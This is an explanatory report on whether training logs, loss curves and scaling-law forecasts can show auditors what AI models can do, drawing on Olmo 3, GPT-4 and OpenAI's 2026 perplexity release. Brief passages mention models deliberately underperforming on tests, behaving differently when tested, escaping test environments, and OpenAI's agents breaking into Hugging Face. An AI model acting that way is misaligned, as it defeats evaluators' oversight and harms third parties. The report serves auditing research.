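# Loss curves and training logs as evidence of what an AI model can do

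## What a training run records and what an auditor would ask of it

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it. It gets its abilities from training, in which software feeds it enormous amounts of text and adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on hundreds or thousands of chips. During training, the developer keeps a log, a time-stamped record of the model's prediction error, settings, data, hardware, restarts, manual interventions and test results. Some developers also train small models first and use their logs to forecast how the large one will perform.

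People who want outsiders to check a company's claims are interested in these records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors have tools for inspecting logs. It also suggests sampling logs at random, and accounting for a company's computing power to find out whether it has built a significant model that the auditors never saw.

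### From raw text to a product

Most of what follows would be hard to describe for a leading commercial model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), on its flagship model that year, omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation and the make-up of the data. The Allen Institute for AI released its Olmo 3 models with their data, code and logs, as well as intermediate copies of the models. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olmo 3* how they made the larger version, which has 32 billion weights.

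The team began by removing duplicates from the data (web pages, academic papers and computer code), filtering the rest and deciding how much of each source to use. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) names the records that a company's own auditors could request at this stage, including the origin and handling of the training data, the filter rules and how much text they discarded. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) would add human decisions, such as who approved the run and which data sources got an exemption from the rules.

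Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, came next. The software splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and the model learns to predict the next one. Olmo 3 processed 5.5 trillion tokens in batches of 8 million. Each batch is one training step, after which the software adjusts the weights and logs the loss, which is the average prediction error, and the learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments. The loss plotted over the whole run is called the loss curve. It typically falls steeply at first, then stays nearly flat for a very long time.

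An auditor can spot departures from a plan in a log this detailed. Ettinger and colleagues planned a learning-rate schedule for 5.93 trillion tokens but stopped early, so the rate ended at 6.21 × 10⁻⁵ instead of the planned 6 × 10⁻⁵, a harmless difference. Pretraining proper took about 9.5 days on 512 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI training) and another 35 days on 1,024 of them, including crashes and restarts.

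The software also saves checkpoints at intervals, each a complete copy of the model at that moment. The institute released its first OLMo models with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and the full set of logged metrics, according to *OLMo* (2024). A checkpoint is much more useful to an auditor than a loss figure because it is a working model that anyone with access can test. Testing a checkpoint before training ends is called in-training evaluation.

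Olmo 3's pretraining ended with two shorter stages. In the first, the team trained two copies in parallel, each on 100 billion tokens of selected material heavy in mathematics and code, and then merged them. In the second, it trained the model on long documents. Merging makes the loss curves harder to interpret because the merged model is not the end point of either run.

Everything after that is post-training. Olmo 3 Think, the variant that reasons step by step before answering, first imitated worked examples and then learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scored ones more likely. During RL, developers watch the average score more than the loss. Post-training also involves far more trial and error. The team tried four learning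 rates side by side for the worked examples and kept the best result. The RL runs took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability, and after the first release the team continued its best run for 21 more days to make the improved Olmo 3.1 Think. A developer that handed over only the log of the winning run would leave out most of what it did.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, finds that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from inference compute, the extra computation spent when a model is used, for instance on long reasoning or on many attempts at one problem. When a model is in use, it is part of a product, with a chat window, web access and other software around it, and the logs instead record who sent which queries, security events and reports of misuse.

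### Loss, compute and the scaling law

Suppose a model gives probability 0.5 to the token that does in fact come next. Its loss on that token is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, which is 0.69. Had it given the right token 0.9, the loss would have been 0.11; had it given 0.01, the loss would have been 4.61. So the model pays heavily for being confidently wrong. The loss in a log is the average of this quantity over many tokens:

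L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability that the model gave to the right one. Lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss and carries the same information. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, meaning that the model is on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

A loss figure means little without the text it was measured on. Computer code is easier to predict than conversation, and two developers who split text into tokens differently will get different average losses on the same page. When Ettinger and colleagues compared models on the answers to test questions, they used bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the answer in bytes instead of tokens. An auditor who receives only a "final loss" would need to ask what text it was measured on and how the developer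 split that text into tokens.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common approximation, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) uses for the previous generation of Olmo, is six times the number of tokens times the number of weights. For the main pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3, that gives 6 × 5.5 trillion × 32 billion, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. Effective compute also accounts for improvements in algorithms, which let the same number of operations produce a better model each year. Apollo Research, which audits AI systems for dangerous abilities, defines it in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* as compute multiplied by the efficiency of learning. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a run that uses it has twice the effective compute for the same number of operations.

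A scaling law is a fitted formula that connects loss to compute, model size or amount of data. OpenAI used this form for GPT-4:

L(C) = aC^b + c

C is training compute and L(C) is the final loss that the formula predicts for it. The constants a, b and c come from fitting the curve to smaller models that have already finished training. a is positive and sets the scale. b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and the magnitude of b determines how fast. c is the irreducible loss, the part that no amount of compute removes. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect language model could not reach zero loss, as *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) explains.

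In an invented example, c is 1.7, b is −0.05, and a small model reaches a loss of 2.7, so 1.0 of its loss is reducible. Ten times the compute cuts the reducible part to 0.89 and the loss to 2.59. A thousand times the compute cuts the loss only to 2.41. Developers spend enormous sums on differences in the first or second decimal place, so a forecast has to be accurate on that scale to be useful.

Most people outside a laboratory care about downstream tasks, such as whether the model can write working code or help someone break into a network, not the second decimal of its loss. Loss and task scores do not improve at the same pace, and some abilities show emergence, with performance staying near chance in smaller models and rising sharply in larger ones.

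### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor would ask whether the developer fixed a prediction in advance and whether it came true. To check, the auditor needs a registered forecast, meaning one dated and locked before anyone knew the result, along with the result and an agreed way to compare the two. The best-known forecast of this general kind is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, which OpenAI says it made shortly after the run began.

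The conduct question is whether the run went as the developer says, including whether it used the stated compute and data and whether anyone intervened. An auditor can check some of this with arithmetic, although a dishonest developer can invent numbers that add up. Ettinger and colleagues report a training speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU. At that speed, the GPU time they report for the main pretraining run would have been enough for about 6.9 trillion tokens, but the model processed 5.5 trillion. The crashes and slow stretches they mention have to account for the missing fifth, and an auditor with the full log could look for each outage.

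The ability question is whether the finished model has, or lacks, the ability that the developer states. A lack of ability is much harder to show, because one clean success proves that a model can do something, while testers who conclude that it cannot have to argue that they tried hard enough to make it succeed.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A developer may predict a model's loss to two decimal places without knowing whether the model will be able to write a computer virus, or may keep careful logs of a run whose results nobody expected. Apollo Research similarly separates evaluations of the AI system from audits of training design, which cover the data, the effective compute and the design of the run.

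### Why testing the finished model is not enough

An auditor who asks only what the model can do, and relies on testing it to find out, faces two problems.

Tests can miss abilities. Evaluators usually design tasks that stand in for a dangerous activity and try to get the model to do them. If they can't, they conclude that the model is probably safe. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out that this assumes the evaluators have drawn out everything the model can do, a job known as elicitation. For harm that a model might cause acting on its own, they see no current way to justify that assumption, since evaluators may not know the right methods and the model may underperform on purpose. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

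Training records are only indirect evidence of what a model can do. If a model fails a hacking test but its log shows weeks of reinforcement learning on hacking tasks, with scores rising throughout, an auditor who has seen the log will distrust the failure and test again. The absence of such training is much weaker evidence that a model can't hack, because models acquire abilities that nobody set out to train. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes, as a more experimental arrangement, that companies give outside evaluators the composition of the training data, details of post-training and full internal test reports. The reports would allow evaluators to validate the published results.

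It is unclear how much logs would add to an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measured how an auditor's success varies with access to a model's internals, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power. Access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer that substituted false responses for the model's real ones, but mattered less for estimating bias between two groups. Those two experiments used small classifiers, and the study left logs and documentation for later work.

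The second obstacle is timing. Some models may be unsafe even to create, because thieves could steal a poorly secured one or a capable one could break out of its test environment. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers try to guard against this by watching for precursor abilities, which are milder skills that should appear before the dangerous one. The method works only if enough training separates the two for somebody to notice the precursor and stop the run, and nobody can yet predict the size of that gap. An auditor would at least need to know how much compute was used between one test and the next, which the log should record. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three early company safety policies, which accordingly provide for testing during training as well as before and after deployment.

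OpenAI ran into the timing problem in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, and a hold on its largest planned RL run. The company cited Astra and a recent incident in which its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety policy had committed it to pausing development at the critical threshold. OpenAI said it based its judgement of Astra on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and a loss curve would not have shown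 that the model was good at hacking.

Outsiders may not be able to test the model at all. Goyal and colleagues recount that three external researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. Investigators in that position have to work from whatever records the company gives them.

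The evidence on what such records are worth comes from several quarters, and each bears on a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question it mainly bears on |
|---|---|
| Developers' own reports of forecasts and results | Forecast |
| Controlled experiments that predict final loss from smaller runs | Forecast |
| Comparisons of loss with scores on downstream tasks | Forecast and ability |
| Track records of task forecasts | Forecast |
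| Reinforcement-learning runs and studies of inference compute | Ability |
| Openly published runs with tests on many checkpoints | Conduct and ability |
| Company practice on in-training evaluations and outside access | Ability |
| Methods for verifying logs | Conduct |
| Legal declarations about large training runs | Conduct |

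## What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4 and what other developers have disclosed

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's performance because a run of that size could not feasibly be repeated with different settings, which is how engineers normally tune a model. It built training software whose results change predictably with scale, then compared the large run with predictions from smaller ones. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI describes two such forecasts, one of the model's final loss and one of its success at writing short programs. It also describes a task on which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong trend.

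### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI trained a series of smaller models with the same methods as GPT-4 and measured the final loss of each on code from its internal codebase, which it says was not in the training data. It chose loss because it tends to be less noisy than other measures when models differ greatly in compute. It then fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to the smaller models, where C is training compute, and used the curve to predict the loss at GPT-4's compute. According to the report, the team made this prediction shortly after the large run started and used no partial results from it. OpenAI reports that the fit predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy", but it shows the predicted and actual losses only on a chart, so readers have to judge the match by eye.

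OpenAI's claim that the team did not look at partial results matters a lot, because someone who has seen the steep first part of a loss curve can predict its end far better than someone who has seen none of it. The only evidence outsiders have for this claim is OpenAI's own statement.

The chart measures compute in multiples of GPT-4's, so C is 1 for GPT-4. Since 1 raised to any power is 1, the formula for GPT-4 reduces to a + c, and the forecast was a single number. OpenAI could have published that number on the day it made the prediction, or deposited it with a third party, without revealing the model's size or cost.

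The report is also unclear about how far OpenAI extrapolated the curve. It says the smaller models used "at most 10,000x less compute" than GPT-4, which could mean that either the largest or the smallest of them used a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Extrapolating across a factor of 10,000 is harder than across a factor of 1,000, and fits of this kind can change depending on which models are included. An auditor would want a list of the smaller models, with the compute and final loss of each.

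### The forecast of programming ability

OpenAI also forecast a result on a downstream task. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, each of which asks for a short Python function. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that an approximate power law connects pass rates to training compute:

−E_P[log(pass_rate(C))] = α × C^(−k)

P is a group of problems, and E_P means the average over that group. The left-hand side is the average logarithm of the pass rates on those problems, with the sign flipped. It is zero for a model that always succeeds and grows as the model fails more often. α and k are positive constants, so the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as compute C increases.

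In an invented example, α is 0.5, k is 0.1, and compute is measured in multiples of GPT-4's. For a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the formula gives 0.5 × 1,000^0.1, or about 1.0, which corresponds to a typical pass rate of 37%. For GPT-4, it gives 0.5, which corresponds to 61%. OpenAI fitted its curve to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and extrapolated from there. Its wording about that compute limit is as loose here as it is for the loss.

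The "typical" pass rate in this example is a geometric mean, which can differ a lot from the ordinary average that developers usually advertise. Suppose a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. Its ordinary average is 50%, but its geometric mean is 30%. A model that passes each problem 30% of the time has the same geometric mean, but an ordinary average of only 30%. So even a perfect forecast of the geometric mean would not determine the ordinary average. In the report, OpenAI separately gives GPT-4's HumanEval score as 67.0%, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, but does not claim to have predicted the 67.0%.

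If a small model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Very low pass rates, such as one success in 100,000 attempts, take a huge number of attempts to measure. OpenAI therefore restricted the method to problems that every model in the comparison solved at least once, given a large budget of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well the smaller models did on them.

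The report plots one bucket, the third easiest, where the forecast was very accurate. It says that the predictions for the other five were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted by an amount the report does not give. The formula may partly explain this miss. It has no counterpart to the irreducible loss c, so it predicts that pass rates will approach 100% as compute grows. If some failures persist however large the model becomes, for instance because a problem is ambiguously worded, they would be most noticeable in the easiest bucket.

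The 15 problems that OpenAI left out resemble the tasks that most worry an auditor. For example, an auditor may fear that the next model will be able to write a working computer virus when today's smaller models can't. This method gives no forecast if the small models fail every time, because it can only extrapolate from a success rate above zero.

### Hindsight Neglect

OpenAI concedes that some abilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. The model reads about a bet and its outcome, then has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. The correct answer depends on the odds at the time, so a model that judges by the outcome gets it wrong.

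GPT-4 reversed the downward trend. A curve fitted to the smaller models' results would have predicted that GPT-4 would do even worse, and OpenAI does not say that it foresaw the reversal. This is a problem for auditors, because a developer could submit an accurate trend line showing that some dangerous ability declines as models grow, and the next model could have the ability anyway.

### What an outsider cannot check

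To repeat the loss forecast, an outsider would need the fitted constants and each model's compute and final loss. The GPT-4 Technical Report omits the constants and, citing competition and safety, gives compute only relative to GPT-4. It includes no raw loss curves, so readers cannot tell whether the run had restarts or interventions that might have affected the result. The test data is private code that outsiders do not have.

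No independent party has confirmed when OpenAI made its predictions. OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval predictions before training ended, using only information available before training began, but it doesn't say where or with whom. It also doesn't say how many forecasts it made in total, so readers can't tell whether it published all of them or only the most accurate.

The report still has some value as evidence. In it, OpenAI makes a specific claim that a former employee could contradict, and admits that its prediction missed on the easiest problems and that one ability went against the trend. But as with a company's press release, readers have to decide whether to believe the report without being able to test it.

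OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions "across various capabilities before large model training begins", and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. It did not mention publishing the predictions or giving them to an outside party, so it could follow the plan without outsiders seeing a forecast, and they could not tell if it failed to do so. Meta later published a task forecast for its Llama 3 models.

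### OpenAI's loss figures from 2026

OpenAI released much more data on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), argued that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but he thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

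The release covers 13 models that OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5, according to Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI models. OpenAI measured each base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining, on one fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The figures are log-perplexities, which is another name for loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that OpenAI associates with different levels:

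| Log-perplexity | Perplexity (calculated) | Model | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Productive reasoning in written steps |
| About 0.76 | 2.14 | A later model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | New abilities, not yet known |

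The loss fell by only 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, yet the GPT-4 report shows that the score on a simulated bar exam rose from around the bottom 10% of test takers to around the top 10%. On AP English Literature, an exam for American high-school students, both models got a 2 out of 5. An auditor could not have predicted from the loss which exam score would rise. The exam scores come from the models after post-training.

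Pachocki stressed that nobody could easily have known in advance which abilities would appear at which level, Free Press Journal reported. Advance predictions would have been most useful for these abilities, but by his account OpenAI does not seem to have had a usable forecast of them. He also predicts further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. This prediction is almost impossible to refute, because he names no task and says that OpenAI doesn't know what the abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

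### How to read the sudden drop

Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the points on the chart. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If the faster rate continued, a developer with a model at a loss of 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months.

But the first line doesn't show how uneven the decline was. At 0.022 a year, loss would fall by between 0.07 and 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026, about as much as it fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and says improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. He concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training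 and the shift to reasoning models.

According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki now lists as a weakness of his own metric that reasoning in written steps makes a model drastically more capable without reducing its perplexity at all. If he is right, an auditor who had followed only OpenAI's pretraining loss would have seen almost no change while the company developed its reasoning models. In 2023 there was better reason to treat a forecast of the base model as a forecast of the product, because OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training.

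Some of the shape may come from how OpenAI measured it. thezvi relays a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer puts more characters into each token, each prediction is harder and the loss per token rises, even for an equally good model. Without a correction, this could have hidden some real progress after GPT-4. thezvi also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects an artefact and that OpenAI admits its held-out dataset is small, but thezvi doubts that this explains the curve.

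The training data could matter more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss on a fixed text, because the models had learned from different data. At their largest scale, 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better models had improved it 3.7-fold. That is about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Olmo 3, so the proportions may differ for leading models.

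The objection applies to OpenAI's chart because the test set consists of code. A developer that adds more code to its training data will probably get a lower loss on code, whether or not the model has improved at anything else. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, a favourable response to the release, names the amount of code in the training mix as one possible source of future gains. A falling line could therefore reflect a more capable model, a different mix of training data, or both. To tell these apart, an auditor would need to know what data each model was trained on and its loss on several kinds of text.

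The chart also plots loss against dates. Raschka would still like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, and this is the most important omission for anyone who wants to check a forecast. Without compute figures, nobody can fit a scaling law to the 13 models or tell whether one of them did better or worse than the law implied. According to a footnote reported by Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation of its research. If OpenAI published compute alongside loss, outsiders could at least see how much of the drop the extra compute accounts for.

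### The reception, and figures from Microsoft and Anthropic

Companies normally guard such figures closely as trade secrets, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* pointed out. Many people welcomed the release for that reason. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it the most important thing the company had published in a while. Cotra hoped that other companies would do the same. A METR employee quoted by thezvi, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was a much better basis for limits than compute, because so much of the recent progress seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

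The critics mostly objected to how Pachocki wanted to use the number. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he did not set a first limit or a date, and that researchers at Google DeepMind had warned that a low score does not prove accuracy. thezvi accepts that mathematical results arrived when the loss reached about 0.76, but points out that everything about these models tends to improve over time. That general progress could explain both the lower loss and the new ability.

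According to Mint, Pachocki says another weakness of the metric is that nobody knows its floor, the irreducible loss of OpenAI's code. He expects progress to appear to slow near the floor, while each small drop in loss corresponds to a larger gain in ability. Whether a limit of 0.70 is strict or lax would then depend on where the floor is.

Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company had run its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, with OpenAI's permission, and got 0.819, close to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two models use the same tokenizer, so their results are directly comparable. Suleyman called the access a special case and suggested that developers with different tokenizers may need to report bits per byte.

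This small exchange is useful for auditing because OpenAI let another organisation use a test set that outsiders could not use in 2023. An auditor with the same set, and with access to the probabilities that a base model gives to each token, could measure the final loss without relying on the developer's log. This measurement would not show what the developer had predicted. Giving the set to an auditor would also be safer than giving it to a rival, which might be tempted to train on it.

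Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which charts the company's own pretraining loss over time next to OpenAI's. Loss falls in both charts. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. His endorsement of loss as a forecasting tool carries some weight because Anthropic competes with OpenAI. The charts show how loss changed over the years, but readers can't tell from them whether the company expected those results.

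### What a checkable forecast would state

A developer could fix most of the problems with the GPT-4 forecasts in a single page, written before the run.

The page would name one quantity. "Loss" is too vague for a model with several pretraining stages, such as Olmo 3, so the forecast has to specify the point in training at which loss will be measured, and the unit. For a task score, the forecast also has to specify the prompt, the number of attempts, the tools allowed, and whether the score is for the base model or the finished product. The HumanEval example shows that even the type of average matters.

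The forecast would identify the test dataset exactly, because a developer that can choose the test text afterwards can pick text on which the forecast happens to succeed. A company that wants to keep its test data private can give the auditor a copy, along with whatever evidence it has that the data stayed out of training.

Developers should describe the method in enough detail for someone else to reproduce the forecast. That includes the smaller models and their results, the formula, the fitted constants, and any runs excluded from the fit, with the reasons. Publishing the formula also protects an honest developer whose plans change. Ettinger and colleagues stopped Olmo 3's pretraining before the end of its schedule, so judging them by a forecast for the planned compute would have been unfair. With the formula, an auditor can calculate the prediction for the compute actually used.

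The forecast also needs an interval, because "high accuracy" is too vague. Suppose OpenAI had predicted a loss of 0.95 for GPT-4 on its 2026 test set, where the model scored 0.91. The error would be only about 4%, but that is half the distance between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A reader could easily miss it on a chart that also has to fit much weaker models. An interval is informative only if it is narrow compared with the differences that people care about.

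A forecast has to be dated before the run starts, or at least before anyone has seen part of its loss curve. If the developer publishes the forecast then, everyone can see that it came first. If the developer wants to keep the number secret until later, it has to deposit the forecast with someone who can prove when it arrived. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026, and some of them will see training checkpoints. The assignments thezvi describes concern alignment, monitoring and safeguards, and he doesn't mention holding or dating forecasts.

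Finally, both sides need a rule for judging the result that covers what happens if the developer cancels the run or never reports the figure. The rule should also make the developer list all its registered forecasts, so that it cannot show only the successes. One accurate forecast is weak evidence, since it could come from a lucky guess or a wide interval. Over many forecasts, about 90% of results should fall inside the developer's 90% intervals. The auditor should also compare the errors with those of a simple method, such as assuming that the new model's loss will equal the old one's. For GPT-4, on the 2026 figures, that assumption would have been off by only 9%.

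An invented example of a complete forecast might read: "If the run uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the model's loss on the deposited test file will be 0.600 bits per byte at the end of the main pretraining stage, with a 90% chance of falling between 0.594 and 0.606. For any other amount of compute, the attached formula gives the forecast. The auditor will measure the loss within 30 days of the end of the stage. If we do not allow the measurement, the forecast counts as failed."

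## How reliably final loss can be predicted from smaller runs

Researchers can predict a large run's final loss L from its training compute C by fitting the curve L(C) = aC^b + c to smaller runs with the same recipe, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. This works well when the gap in compute between the small runs and the large one is small. When the gap is large, tiny errors in the small runs turn into large errors in the forecast, and two competent teams can fit the same data and get different answers.

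### A forecast from three small runs

Suppose a developer trains three models with a millionth, a hundred-thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the compute planned for the large run, and gets final losses of 2.991, 2.581 and 2.256. (The figures are invented.) The first tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 0.410 and the second by 0.325. The irreducible loss c cancels out of these differences, so each tenfold increase multiplies the reducible loss by their ratio, 0.793. The exponent b is the base-10 logarithm of 0.793, about −0.10.

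The largest of the three models has a reducible loss of 0.325 × 0.793 / (1 − 0.793), or about 1.24, which leaves 1.01 for c. Four more tenfold increases to reach full scale would reduce the 1.24 to 1.24 × 0.793⁴, or 0.49, so the forecast is 1.01 + 0.49 = 1.50.

If the middle loss had been 0.01 higher, at 2.591, the ratio would be 0.8375, c would drop to 0.53 and the forecast would drop to about 1.38. Without rounding the three losses to three decimals, the forecast would be 1.37, so the fit is sensitive even to rounding. If the middle loss had been 0.01 lower, c would be 1.31 and the forecast 1.61. For comparison, the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on OpenAI's test set was 0.08. The developer would get no warning from the fit, because a curve with three constants passes exactly through any three such points.

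Adding one larger run can reduce the forecast's error more than repeating the existing runs. If each of the three losses has an independent random error of about 0.01, the forecast has a standard error of about 0.15. Training every model four times with different random seeds and averaging the results would halve the standard error. The developer would need more than 200 runs at each size to reduce it to 0.01 by repetition alone. A single extra run at a thousandth of the target compute would reduce it from 0.15 to about 0.05, because it widens the range of the fit and shortens the extrapolation.

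The developer can also use the extra run as a test, by fitting the curve to the three smaller models and comparing its prediction for the fourth with the actual loss. In the example, the correct fit predicts 2.00 and the two faulty ones predict 1.98 and 2.02, so the developer might notice the error while it is still small. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) recommends held-out checks like this one and repeated seeds. It also warns that a change in the data or the optimization can alter the curve itself, in which case repeating the small runs will not help.

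### Kaplan against Hoffmann

The best-known case of small runs misleading researchers concerns how to divide compute between model size and training text. Researchers write the best model size as N ∝ C^a, where C is the amount of compute and the exponent a is unrelated to the a in the loss formula.

Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the best model size for a given amount of compute grows as compute to the power 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for the number of tokens processed in each training step. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5 in 2022. With ten times the compute, an exponent of 0.88 means a model 7.6 times as large trained on only 1.3 times as much text, whereas 0.5 means about 3.2 times as much of both. Hoffmann's team tested its result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, which beat larger models that had used similar compute. For Chinchilla's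 compute budget, Kaplan's formula gives about 3.8 trillion weights, or about 820 billion with the adjustment.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found out why in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They analysed more than 900 training runs on two public datasets, with models of 5 million to 901 million weights. They started with a close copy of Kaplan's set-up and corrected it step by step.

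| Experiment | Exponent on OpenWebText2 | Exponent on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.864 | 0.835 |
| Also count the computation in the model's last layer | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Also shorten the warmup for small models | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Also lower the learning rate over each run to suit its length | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Constant learning rate instead, with batch size and optimizer settings tuned for each model size | 0.518 | 0.497 |

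Most of these faults affected small models more than large ones, so they changed the slope of the trend. Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup, the opening phase of a run in which the learning rate rises gradually, lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model size, so small models were still warming up when they should have nearly finished training.

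Hoffmann's team had attributed the disagreement to Kaplan's learning-rate schedule, but correcting the schedule barely changed the exponent. Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*. They simulated small models using Hoffmann's formula, counted weights the way Kaplan had, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's 0.73.

The dispute was about model size, but it also affects forecasts of loss. Porian and colleagues found that the shorter warmup and the tuning each improved the loss by up to 0.5 at small scale but by very little at larger scale. A curve fitted to untuned small models therefore partly reflects poor training settings, which matter less as models grow. Only the losses from the fully tuned experiment followed a curve that extrapolated well. To test that curve, Porian and colleagues trained a 901-million-weight model with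 about three times the most compute used in their main experiment, and its loss of 2.943 was in line with the trend. This is good evidence for short extrapolations, but a factor of three is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 or more that OpenAI claimed for GPT-4.

### One set of runs, two formulas

Even with the training runs finished and the losses known, the fitting can go wrong. Hoffmann's team estimated the best model size by three methods, one of which was to fit a formula for the loss itself:

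L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 usable runs from a chart in Hoffmann's paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot to within about 0.01. Their constants differed considerably from the published ones:

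| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

For a model with 1 billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens, well inside the range of the data, both formulas give a loss of 2.53. At Chinchilla's scale (70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens), they give 1.92 and 1.97. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with 20 tokens per weight, they give 1.80 and 1.88. An auditor who compared the formulas only on small models would have no reason to prefer either.

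Hoffmann's constants imply that a model at Chinchilla's scale should be trained on about 70 tokens per weight, while the refit implies about 20. Hoffmann's team trained Chinchilla on 20, which its other two methods supported.

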